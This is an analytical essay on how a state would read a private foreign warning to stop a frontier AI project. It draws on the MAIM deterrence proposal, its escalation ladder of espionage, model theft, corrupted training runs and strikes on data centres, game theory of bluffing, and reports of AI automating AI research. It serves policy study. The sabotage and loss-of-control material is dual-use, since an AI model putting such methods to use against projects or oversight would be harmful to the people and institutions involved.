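# How a rival would interpret a private warning about its AI project

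## What a private warning about an AI project is, and what its recipient must work out

A private warning about an AI project is a non-public message in which one government demands that a project in another country stop or slow down, and states or implies a penalty for refusal. These warnings concern frontier projects, the few that train the most capable AI systems, mostly inside American and Chinese companies. Governments sent similar warnings about nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Since 2025, some strategists have argued that states will threaten one another over AI in much the same way. Whether such a threat calms a crisis or starts one depends largely on how the recipient interprets it.

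Suppose China's ambassador in Washington asks for an unscheduled meeting with the US national security adviser and reads aloud from a single sheet of paper, which he takes away with him. He says Beijing is aware that since October an American laboratory has been letting its AI systems design their own successors at a data centre, which he names. China regards the work as a danger to itself and to everyone else. It asks that the work stop within thirty days and that Washington show that it has stopped. If the work continues, China will have to consider measures of its own, which he declines to specify. An American envoy in Beijing could just as easily deliver the same warning about a Chinese laboratory. In either case, the sender is the state that issues the warning, and the recipient is the government or laboratory that has to interpret it.

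Small changes would turn the message into something else. If the Chinese foreign ministry had published the text, it would be a public threat, and both leaders would have to answer to their own citizens for their next move. If the ambassador had offered a matching pause in China, it would be a negotiating offer, and Washington would lose only the deal by refusing. If he had only handed over evidence of a dangerous flaw and left the Americans to decide what to do about it, it would be a safety alert, which even rivals have reason to give each other. Diplomats also mix these forms. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. A warning could arrive through that channel among routine items, and the recipient would first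 have to recognize it as a warning.

The demand in the example is compellence, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for threats meant to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. Deterrence discourages them from starting. A state can yield to deterrence by doing nothing, and need never admit that the threat influenced it, but to yield to compellence it has to change course by a deadline, in a way the sender can see, which shows that threats work on it. It must also believe the sender's assurance that it will not be punished anyway if it complies. The ambassador's sheet contains a deadline and a threat but no assurance.

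### Why a state would send one

The sender of such a message could fear that the rival will succeed, or that it will lose control of a system that then threatens everybody. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats these fears as equally serious. If the rival succeeds, an AI far better than people at research could give it new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. The paper distinguishes two degrees of advantage, "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, and a "strategic monopoly", with which it could escape nuclear deterrence altogether, for instance by locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher. Fear of either the rival's success or its loss of control gives a government a motive to interfere before the project is finished.

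CNAS disputes the first premise. It argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that could prove unworkable. But a sender that fears a rival's dominance will act on that fear even if it is mistaken, and CNAS itself advises Washington to run a scenario exercise on when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI effort. Chinese officials can read that advice too, and they would interpret any American message with it in mind.

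The recipient needs to know whether Beijing fears loss of control or American dominance. If it fears loss of control, the two governments share a danger and the warning is partly a favour. If it fears dominance, Beijing is asking the leader in a race to give up its lead. The text alone won't settle which it is, because a sender motivated only by rivalry would still do better to talk about shared dangers. A warning is a ploy if its stated concern is feigned and its aim is to slow a competitor. Such a ploy is hard to dismiss outright because the concern itself may be respectable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. An American official could therefore hear from a Chinese ambassador roughly what leading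 American researchers were already publishing.

### The sabotage ladder and its missing rung

The fullest account of the threat that would back such a message is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the central proposal of *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states are deterred from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that the great powers already deter each other this way, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and saboteurs could attack it while it was being built.

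They set out the possible interventions as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage against a laboratory's staff, devices and buildings. The next is covert sabotage, in which the attacker steals the trained model or quietly degrades its training so that it performs worse than expected. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them come third, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. The highest rung is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Most of these would be preventive attacks, meaning sabotage or strikes intended to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

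The published escalation ladder does not include a private demand to stop. The omission is odd, because its authors plainly want states to talk. They urge AI powers to "clarify the escalation ladder" so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage as the start of a larger war, and they expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, lists three tools for shaping a rival's sense of risk: precise redlines, deliberate ambiguity and ongoing communication. It adds that where communication fails, early acts of sabotage can themselves signal that the rival has crossed a line.

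Nobody has said at what stage the demand comes. This is a practical difficulty for the recipient, because the ambassador might read out the same statement whether the warning is early or late. The warning is early, with months to spare, if the sender talks first and sabotages later. It is late if the sender has already spent a year secretly trying to spoil the laboratory's training runs and failed.

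Critics of MAIM doubt that it would be stable, and some doubt that any state would carry out the threat. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a very similar world, "Threat of Sabotage", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and rate its risk of war as high. They worry mainly that it would stay stable only while governments could see into each other's projects and damage them. Laboratories would need security that keeps out terrorists but still lets in rival states, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

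Another criticism concerns the demand to halt. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that halts its own programme loses essentially as much as one whose programme is attacked, so it has little reason to comply. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a rival determined to press on, because they push it towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence but a much weaker one of compellence, because a rival that changes its methods and carries on has not stopped.

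### What "stop" would mean

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without people directing the work. They distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research. In their example, an AI that does first-class AI research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times. Even if bottlenecks elsewhere meant that progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

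This definition is clear enough, but it is much harder to apply in practice, because the leading laboratories have already gone part of the way and publish reports on their progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour by OpenAI's research staff; before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or release a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

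OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report on 18 November (2026). According to EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

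Google's statements are harder to reconcile. In October, the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may well be compatible. The News International explains the phrase as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug later systems, which falls outside recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. But a Chinese analyst who had to brief a minister on 1 December would have had both statements available, and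 the more alarming one was newer.

Evidence from outside the companies does not settle where the line is either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The best attempt reached 15% of the human method's gain, which is a long way from AI that can do without its makers. But according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR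 discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

On his sheet, the ambassador demands that the laboratory stop letting AI systems design their successors. The laboratory can truthfully reply that it does no such thing, because people still choose the projects. It can also concede that agents do more hours of work there than the staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026, but still describes a gap between present systems and one that could design its own successor. That gap closes gradually, so a message meant as deterrence ("do not start a recursion") can reach the laboratory as compellence ("stop what you have been doing since the spring").

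A narrower demand is easier to state but also easier to get round, as OpenAI's September report illustrates. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline, so the total in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. The chips were valuable, and researchers found other uses for them without trying to evade the restriction. A laboratory that obeyed a foreign demand to stop training one named model might do the same in good faith, and a sender monitoring the data centre's electricity consumption would see no change.

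The sender could instead ask the laboratory to stop using AI agents in its research altogether. That request is clearer, but the laboratory would give up a great deal by complying. In a hypothetical survey in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the agents.

David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. If Abecassis is right, a warning with a thirty-day deadline is useless once the recursion has begun. A sender who believes him will have to send it well before then, about work that looks ordinary to the people doing it.

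### Four readings of the same message

The recipient could take the warning as a bluff, a threat the sender does not intend to carry out if ignored. Officials might focus instead on the mention of the data centre's name and the month of October, and conclude that the sender has penetrated the project, meaning that it has hidden access through people, networks or devices. They could see the thirty-day deadline as the last step before an attack, a final notice given so that the sender can later say it gave one. Or they could treat the warning as a reason to work faster and to harden the project, which means protecting it against spying and attack through secrecy, dispersal or stronger security.

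A government would probably hold several of these views at once. The national security adviser might believe that Beijing has a source inside the laboratory, doubt that Beijing would start a conflict over a training run, and still tell the company to hunt for the source and speed up its work. Different offices would also favor different views, since counter-intelligence officers look for leaks and military planners look for attacks.

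### Evidence by analogy

It is hard to establish whether any government has yet sent such a warning about a frontier AI project, because these warnings are private by definition. Hendrycks and Khoja have good reason to cite an example but cite none, and they discuss threats between AI powers hypothetically. The evidence on how a recipient would react is therefore indirect, coming from theory, experiments and, above all, attempts to stop nuclear programmes.

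For that purpose, the most useful cases in nuclear history are those in which one state tried to keep another from finishing a weapon. They resemble the ambassador's warning far more than mutual assured destruction does, because MAIM depends on acting first, while mutual assured destruction depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the closer parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds an older example from the early 1960s, when Washington seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme.

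AI and nuclear weapons programmes differ in ways that affect how a recipient would read a warning. A bomb project has a recognisable end, usually a test that seismographs detect around the world. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, so sender and recipient could disagree in good faith about how close the project is. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, but the chips that train a frontier model may be serving customers the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a state might attack data centres that merely run consumer services. Private companies often run AI projects, so the government that receives the warning may know less about the project than the government that sent it.

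AI projects also differ from nuclear ones in the danger they pose to their builders, and this difference favours the sender. The nearest nuclear counterpart is the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control. A sender who could show the recipient evidence of such a risk could argue that stopping is in the recipient's own interest, an argument no one had against a uranium plant.

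Unlike a stock of plutonium, however, a trained model can be copied by a spy, and CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A recipient in Beijing who knew of that advice would have reason to wonder whether an American demand for a pause was meant to end the work or to give the Americans time to catch up. Compliance is also harder to prove. A government that gives up a reactor can let inspectors watch it being filled with concrete, but a laboratory that has stopped one kind of research on a hundred thousand chips, and kept the chips, has very little to show them.

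## Reading the warning as a bluff

An American official who concluded that the Chinese ambassador was bluffing would have a respectable argument. Beijing gains if the laboratory stops, whether or not it intended to act on a refusal. Having an ambassador read a prepared statement takes almost no effort, and if the Americans ignore him and nothing follows, few people will ever know. Washington has no sure way to find out what Beijing intends. If all of this is true, a Chinese government that would never act has as much reason to send the ambassador as one that would, so his visit doesn't help the official tell whether Beijing would act. On this argument, someone who put the chance of Chinese sabotage at 30% before the visit should still put it at 30% afterward.

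Game theorists call a private warning cheap talk because a false one is as easy to send as a true one. Many political scientists think public threats are different. A leader who threatens a rival on television and then backs down may lose political support at home, a loss known as an audience cost. That risk should discourage leaders from making public threats they don't mean, but they don't face it when they give a warning in private.

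### What a failed bluff costs

A bluff can be worth making in private even when it would not be worth making in public. Let G be what the sender gains if the recipient yields, R what the sender loses if the recipient refuses and the sender then does nothing, and p the chance that the recipient yields. The sender's average gain from bluffing is pG − (1 − p)R, which is positive when p is greater than R/(G + R). Suppose G is 100, and R is 50 for a public bluff and 10 for a private one. The sender then gains on average from a public bluff if the recipient yields more than one time in three, and from a private bluff if the recipient yields more than one time in eleven. If recipients yield one time in five, the sender gains 12 on average from a private bluff and loses 20 from a public one. In that case, only senders who meant their threats would make them in public, but bluffers might also make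 them in private.

The figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the ratio of R to G. A government that believed its rival was about to gain lasting dominance might put G at 1,000. The thresholds would then fall to about 5% and 1%, and even public bluffs would be tempting. So the higher the stakes in AI, the less reassurance a recipient can take from a threat being public.

R may also be smaller than the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them (*The Cost of Empty Threats*, 2011). If the penalty for a failed public bluff is 15 instead of 50, its threshold is 13%, not far above the 9% for a private one. In November 1958, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly gave the Western powers six months to withdraw from West Berlin, but he had dropped the ultimatum by the following May. Katagiri and Min cite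 a historian's judgment that the original declaration was "ninety percent improvisation" (*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, 2018). Khrushchev issued a second ultimatum in 1961 and stayed in power until 1964.

Americans expect foreign leaders to lose approval at home if they make empty threats. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country that threatens to remove a US military base from a neighbour by force and then does nothing. The share who thought the country's people would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader made no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference too small to be meaningful. Earlier theorists had expected democracies to have an advantage because their voters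 can remove a leader who backs down. This evidence suggests that Americans would not discount a public threat from Beijing just because China has no elections. However, the respondents were all American, and Chinese officials may judge an American president differently.

A recipient can also raise R by publishing the warning. If the sender expects an even chance of publication, its average loss from a failed private bluff rises from 10 to 30, and the threshold rises from 9% to 23%. The ambassador lowered this risk by taking his sheet of paper with him. A bluffer would take that precaution, and so would a serious sender who wanted to let the Americans comply without embarrassment.

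### Why a private threat may still be believable

Governments still make private threats, and other governments often take them seriously. The political scientist Anne Sartori explains this by reputation. If an adversary catches a state bluffing, it will ignore that state's next private message, so states have reason to save their threats for matters they would fight over. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) recounts one of Sartori's examples, from 1968. If President Johnson had threatened the Soviet Union over Czechoslovakia without meaning it, the United States might have gained a reputation for bluffing and weakened its position over Berlin. Today's counterpart to Berlin would be Taiwan, and a Chinese government that bluffed over a data centre would have to consider whether Washington would believe its next private message about Taiwan. In the arithmetic above, R for a private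 bluff would include all the later warnings that nobody believed.

This works only if the sender has a reputation to lose. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field), the think-tank researcher Oscar Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that Washington might mistake a serious one for another bluff. If American officials already discount Chinese warnings, Beijing risks little by bluffing again, and it will struggle to be believed when it is serious.

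Robert Trager's own explanation, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), relies on the risks of making a threat rather than on reputation. Besides yielding or refusing, a threatened state can build arms, find new allies, mobilise its troops or strike first. A state that cares little about the issue will not want to provoke these responses, so the recipient of a threat can infer that the sender probably cares a good deal. Trager compares the sender to a job applicant who could exaggerate his flying hours. If the job is for a pilot, the employer can partly believe him even without checking, because an applicant who lies to get the job may crash.

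Trager's historical case is a private exchange in the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. No German voter heard the answer, and it was so noncommittal that nobody could have accused Germany of bluffing if it had later stood aside. Yet the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, thought it had created a "new situation" between the two countries, and a Russian diplomat later wrote that it led Russia to drop the idea of declaring war on Austria. According to Trager, the Germans worried about what Russia would do if it believed them, and that worry was the reason to believe them.

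The recipient's counter-preparation can make up for the missing audience cost. If an unsuccessful private warning leads the recipient to take precautions that leave the sender another 40 worse off, the bluffing threshold rises from one in eleven to one in three, the same as for the public threat. In an AI dispute the obvious precaution is hardening, which would leave the sender unable to see what the project was doing. A sender that really feared the project, as it claimed, would badly want to avoid this.

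A sender that only wanted to delay a competitor might be glad to see it spend research money on protection, which Hendrycks and Khoja count as a benefit of threats. If that shift in spending is worth 5 to the sender, the net loss from a failed private bluff falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold falls to one in 21. Trager's mechanism would then work poorly against the sender that an American official is most likely to suspect. This would not apply to a sender that has been keeping up by stealing the laboratory's models, because better security would stop the thefts.

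In Trager's model, a highly resolved state sometimes says nothing, because a warning would give the other side time to prepare. If Beijing had already decided to corrupt the laboratory's next training run, it would be foolish to send an ambassador to complain first. Some of the most determined states may therefore never send a warning, and many of the governments that do will be hoping that words are enough.

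How much a warning can convey also depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. Cheap talk conveys nothing in a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In economists' models, it becomes more precise as the players' interests converge. American officials who see AI purely as a race for dominance would, by this logic, learn nothing from the ambassador's warning. They have more reason to listen if they share some of his fear that the laboratory could lose control of its systems, since neither government would want to mislead the other about that.

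Kurizaki concedes in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that private threats are not very credible. In the paper's model, though, such a threat can compel as well as a fully credible public one, because both leaders have domestic audiences and a leader who gives way in secret escapes punishment at home. As Trager describes the result, the private threat does not raise the recipient's estimate of the chance that the sender will act, but does not reduce it to zero either. A recipient may therefore comply with a warning it thinks is probably a bluff, because complying in secret does it little harm. If an American laboratory quietly changed its plans after the ambassador's visit, Beijing could not conclude that Washington had believed him.

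Kurizaki's argument also implies that bluffers have two reasons to prefer private warnings to public ones. R is lower in private, and if recipients yield more readily there, p is higher too. The effect may be modest for AI, because a frontier laboratory would find it hard to hide a halt from its staff, investors and customers. Delaney suggests that Washington could get round this by saying it is slowing down because of its own safety worries. People might well believe that explanation, now that OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly asked companies to slow down.

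### What officials in Berlin and survey respondents believed

The most detailed evidence on how a government reacts to private threats comes from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents from it, most of them declassified. They used 3,977 State Department telegrams for private Soviet statements, many reporting conversations with Soviet officials. They used 10,715 Soviet broadcasts and press releases translated by American monitors for public statements, and 3,726 internal White House documents for American opinion. They coded a sample of passages by hand for signs that the Soviet Union was willing to use force over Berlin, then trained a statistical model to code the rest. They also took 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports. In 81 of these acts, military convoys were stopped or detained.

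They then examined whether the White House worried more about Soviet resolve in weeks with more threats or more hostile acts. When they counted only statements by senior Soviet officials, each additional private threat was associated with a long-run increase of 5 to 8% in the number of White House documents expressing this concern. The increase was 2 to 3% for a public threat, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 12 to 15% for a hostile act. These effects are small. The White House produced about two and a half such documents in an average week, so even a private threat corresponded to at most about a fifth of an additional document.

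Katagiri and Min attribute the ranking to noise. Officials have too much to read, and acts stand out. Public statements are numerous and addressed to several audiences at once, so a foreign reader can always suppose that the alarming parts were meant for someone else. In October 1973 the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show Moscow it was serious, and many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract the public from Watergate. A private message has only one addressee. If China's foreign ministry published the ambassador's text, some American analysts would certainly say that Beijing was performing for its own public, but they could not say that about the same text delivered privately.

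One limit of the method is that other alarming things probably happened in the same weeks as Soviet threats, and telegrams from Bonn and Berlin would have reported both. Katagiri and Min got largely the same results when they compared one week's threats with the next week's documents, which reduces this problem a little. The study also measures American alarm, not whether the threats were true, and Khrushchev's first ultimatum came to nothing. In Berlin, the governments involved also knew what the dispute was about and had troops there, whereas a president might first hear of the data centre from the ambassador's warning.

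A survey experiment found the opposite order. In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, Takei (2024) asked 1,203 US citizens how likely a country was to stand firm in an international crisis. This was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many details of a scenario to see which ones change people's answers. Public and private threats both made respondents think the country would stand firm, but public threats had a slightly larger effect. That effect also depended on domestic political conditions, which Takei interprets as a sign of audience costs.

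The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Takei's respondents read a short scenario containing everything they needed to know, so no other statements distracted them from a public threat, and the theoretical advantage of speaking in public could take effect. White House staff had to pick Soviet threats out of thousands of pages, where a public threat was easily missed. The difference between ordinary citizens and officials may matter less, since Takei and colleagues report that earlier research on how people judge resolve found much the same pattern among the American public and members of the Israeli parliament. The Berlin evidence is closer to the ambassador's case because it concerns real officials and real threats. Both studies count against the claim that private words carry no weight, and publicity added only a little in Takei's experiment.

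Katagiri and Min's ranking also suggests that an American official would take the ambassador more seriously if an action accompanied his warning. If the data centre's power had failed for an hour on the morning of his visit, Washington would probably worry more about the power cut than about the warning he read out.

### Whether a state would attack over an AI project

The Soviet army could plainly carry out the Soviet threats over Berlin. It is much less clear that any government would attack another's AI project, and an official who thinks an attack unlikely will treat the warning as a bluff however it is delivered. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, give several reasons to think it unlikely. Training an AI system is normal and legal, and firing missiles at a data centre is far outside what states accept. Before attacking, China's leaders would need great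 confidence that American AI was about to become decisive, and they might reasonably doubt this if their own companies were only about six months behind. An attack could also fail, since a company can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere.

Their main objection is that the attack might start a war. They point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide to risk American superintelligence rather than attack.

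Hendrycks and Khoja draw the opposite conclusion from the same American policy. They say it shows that vague threats can work, because nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation and no rival seems eager to find out. Both arguments are sound within limits, but they help different countries. If the American threat deters cyberattacks on power grids, it may also deter China from carrying out the ambassador's warning. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so an American cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory would face a less explicit threat of nuclear retaliation. On this point, Beijing has somewhat less reason than Washington to assume that the other side is bluffing.

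David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), divides the credibility of a threat into capability and will, and has doubts about both. On capability, he argues that sabotage would delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers monitor a training run closely and can return to the last good version if someone tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but he has yet to see sabotage, or even air strikes, halt AI development. To threaten anything worse than delay, a sender would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which is riskier for the sender and therefore harder to believe. He also asks why, if the incentives are so strong, export controls are the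 only such measure that governments have visibly used.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the attackers are better placed than this suggests. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Spying on rival technology and preparing to disrupt it is already the job of intelligence services and military hackers. A six-month lead should not reassure a rival, because a laboratory that fully automated its research could turn it into a very large one. They also argue that norms change when the strategic situation does, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

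Their reply makes a stronger case that a state could attack the data centre than that it would. Military hackers prepare some attacks that nobody ever orders, so a plan for the data centre is weak evidence that a president or a Politburo would approve it. The comparison with 1930 shows that norms can change, but the official has thirty days and needs to know whether they already have. The lack of visible action that Abecassis asks about is some evidence that they haven't, although successful covert sabotage would also leave outsiders with nothing to see.

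Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a further 60% chance that the United States would then back down, which makes the whole sequence about 25% likely. Only the first two steps matter to the official, and together they come to 42%. These are one researcher's guesses, and they do not account for whether China had sent a warning first. Still, Delaney co-wrote one of the main critiques of AI deterrence, and even his estimate of serious sabotage is far too high for anyone to dismiss the ambassador out of hand.

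Delaney's figure also covers very different acts. His list starts with cyberattacks on training runs and moves through hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinating researchers and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high above the United States. He thinks the likelihood falls steeply down the list. The ambassador spoke only of "measures". A sender can be serious about hacking and have no intention of launching missiles, so a recipient who asks whether the sender is bluffing needs to decide which measure the question is about. A vague threat is also easier to carry out, because a minor measure can fulfil it.

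American warnings to Beijing have their own credibility problem. If the United States is ahead, Chinese officials may wonder why it would risk a war over a project that trails its own. They could conclude that Washington is bluffing, or that it means the threat but has not given the real reason for it.

### When the threat is real and the reason is not

A warning is a bluff if the sender won't carry out the threat, and a ploy if the sender's stated reason is false. Officials can easily confuse the two because both make the sender look dishonest, but they call for different responses. A government that is terrified of losing control of AI may be unwilling to attack, which would make its warning a bluff even though its fear is real. Another government may have no such fear and still be prepared to wreck a competitor's data centre. It is dangerous to assume that China won't act because it only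 wants to hold America back, since that is itself a motive for sabotage.

Suspicion of a ploy is especially strong when the sender also restricts the rival's access to chips. The United States limits China's access to the advanced chips that frontier AI requires. Suppose an American envoy now tells Beijing that a Chinese project is dangerous and must stop. Chinese officials already know that the chip limits slow their laboratories, and stopping the project would slow them further. Washington would send this message whether it feared a catastrophe or simply wanted to stay ahead, so the message gives Beijing no reason to abandon its existing belief that Washington wants to stay ahead.

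It would not help much if the envoy were sincere. Chinese officials would still see that a halt hurts the side with fewer chips more, because that side would have trouble making up the lost time. An American official can worry about uncontrolled AI and also be pleased that a halt would keep China second.

Washington would be just as suspicious of the Chinese ambassador, for a different reason. If China is about six months behind, a six-month American halt would erase the lead, so China could want one even if it had no safety concerns. American officials who believe that chip controls are working might even welcome the warning as a sign that Beijing cannot catch up by ordinary means.

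The size of the demand is hard to interpret for the same reason. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, argues that asking for a lot is risky because the sender may lose a smaller concession it could have had without a fight. A large demand therefore suggests that the sender is willing to fight. The ambassador demanded that the work stop completely and that Washington prove it had stopped, when he might have asked only for an inspection. By Trager's logic, that is evidence against a bluff. But a competitor trying to do the most damage to an American laboratory would also demand a complete stop, so the same demand makes a ploy look more likely.

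A sender can make its warning more believable by giving up its claim on another issue. In the model in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, words alone are uninformative when only one issue is in dispute, but they can be very informative when there are two. In Trager's example, the recipient initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the sender would fight over the first issue. If the sender announces that it will fight over the first and not the second, the recipient becomes certain about the first, because the sender has given up its claim to the second. If the sender says it will fight over both, the recipient's estimate of the chance that it would go to war unless it got both rises from 36% to only 69%, because senders who would fight over neither issue also say this. President Kennedy did something similar in Vienna in 1961, when he told Khrushchev that they were not now talking about Laos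 because he wanted to be believed about Berlin.

The ambassador could have used this approach by saying that China would drop its objections to American chip controls and cared only about AI systems designing their own successors. He would then have given up something that a mere competitor badly wants. An American envoy would find this harder. The natural concession would be to relax the chip controls, but a fully automated research programme would run on those same chips, so an envoy who truly feared such a programme would be very unlikely to offer them. Washington would have to give up something else, perhaps in trade, and Beijing might not accept that as proof that the warning was sincere.

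The sender could also stop doing what it complains about. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. But Delaney also thinks that a China worried enough to resort to sabotage would probably accept limits on its own work in return for an American slowdown. If the sender had already stopped such research at home, and the other side could verify this, it would be hard to accuse the sender of a ploy. The ambassador's sheet mentions no restraint in China. This does not prove bad faith, but an American official would be right to ask about it first.

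The ambassador brought no evidence of the danger. Such evidence would help because American researchers could test it without trusting Chinese motives.

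## Reading the warning as proof that the project has been penetrated

The ambassador offered no proof that the work was dangerous, but his sheet gave the name of the data centre and the month in which the laboratory began letting AI systems design their successors. An American official who thought the ambassador was bluffing might hesitate after hearing these details, and would certainly want to know how Beijing had found out. The sender faces a dilemma because the recipient can dismiss an accusation without evidence as a guess, but can use evidence to work out what the sender has learned, and perhaps how, and then cut off the source.

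The Americans would have more to fear than exposure, because a spy who can read a laboratory's training records may also be able to copy the model or corrupt the next training run. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that spying to follow a rival's progress differs only slightly from stealing secrets to beat that rival.

### When a secret is worth revealing

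States face a similar choice with secret weapons. A rival can't be impressed by a weapon it doesn't know about, but revealing the weapon may help the rival find a defence. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long examine this choice in long peacetime rivalries and conclude that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability when the state could duplicate it and the rival might be unable to counter it.

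Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. Holmes (2020) recounts in *Article Review 145* that the early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to come fairly close to American shores. Later missiles flew further while Western tracking improved, and the submarines withdrew to waters near home, where aircraft and surface ships could protect them. Holmes adds that a state can often show a capability while hiding the technical details behind it.

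This reasoning only partly applies to intelligence sources. Revealing that a navy can find submarines brings a political gain because it frightens their owner. A spy in a laboratory is useful in a warning mainly because he makes the accusation believable. He is also much easier to counter. The Soviet navy had to change where its submarines operated, whereas a laboratory can cancel an employee's access in an afternoon. It is also harder to hide how one learned a secret than how a missile works, because the recipient knows who had access to the secret and can use that to trace the source.

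Hidden access to a laboratory's network is closer to a weapon, because saboteurs could use it to spoil a training run. If Beijing revealed such access, it would show that it could carry out its threat, but it would probably lose that ability within days.

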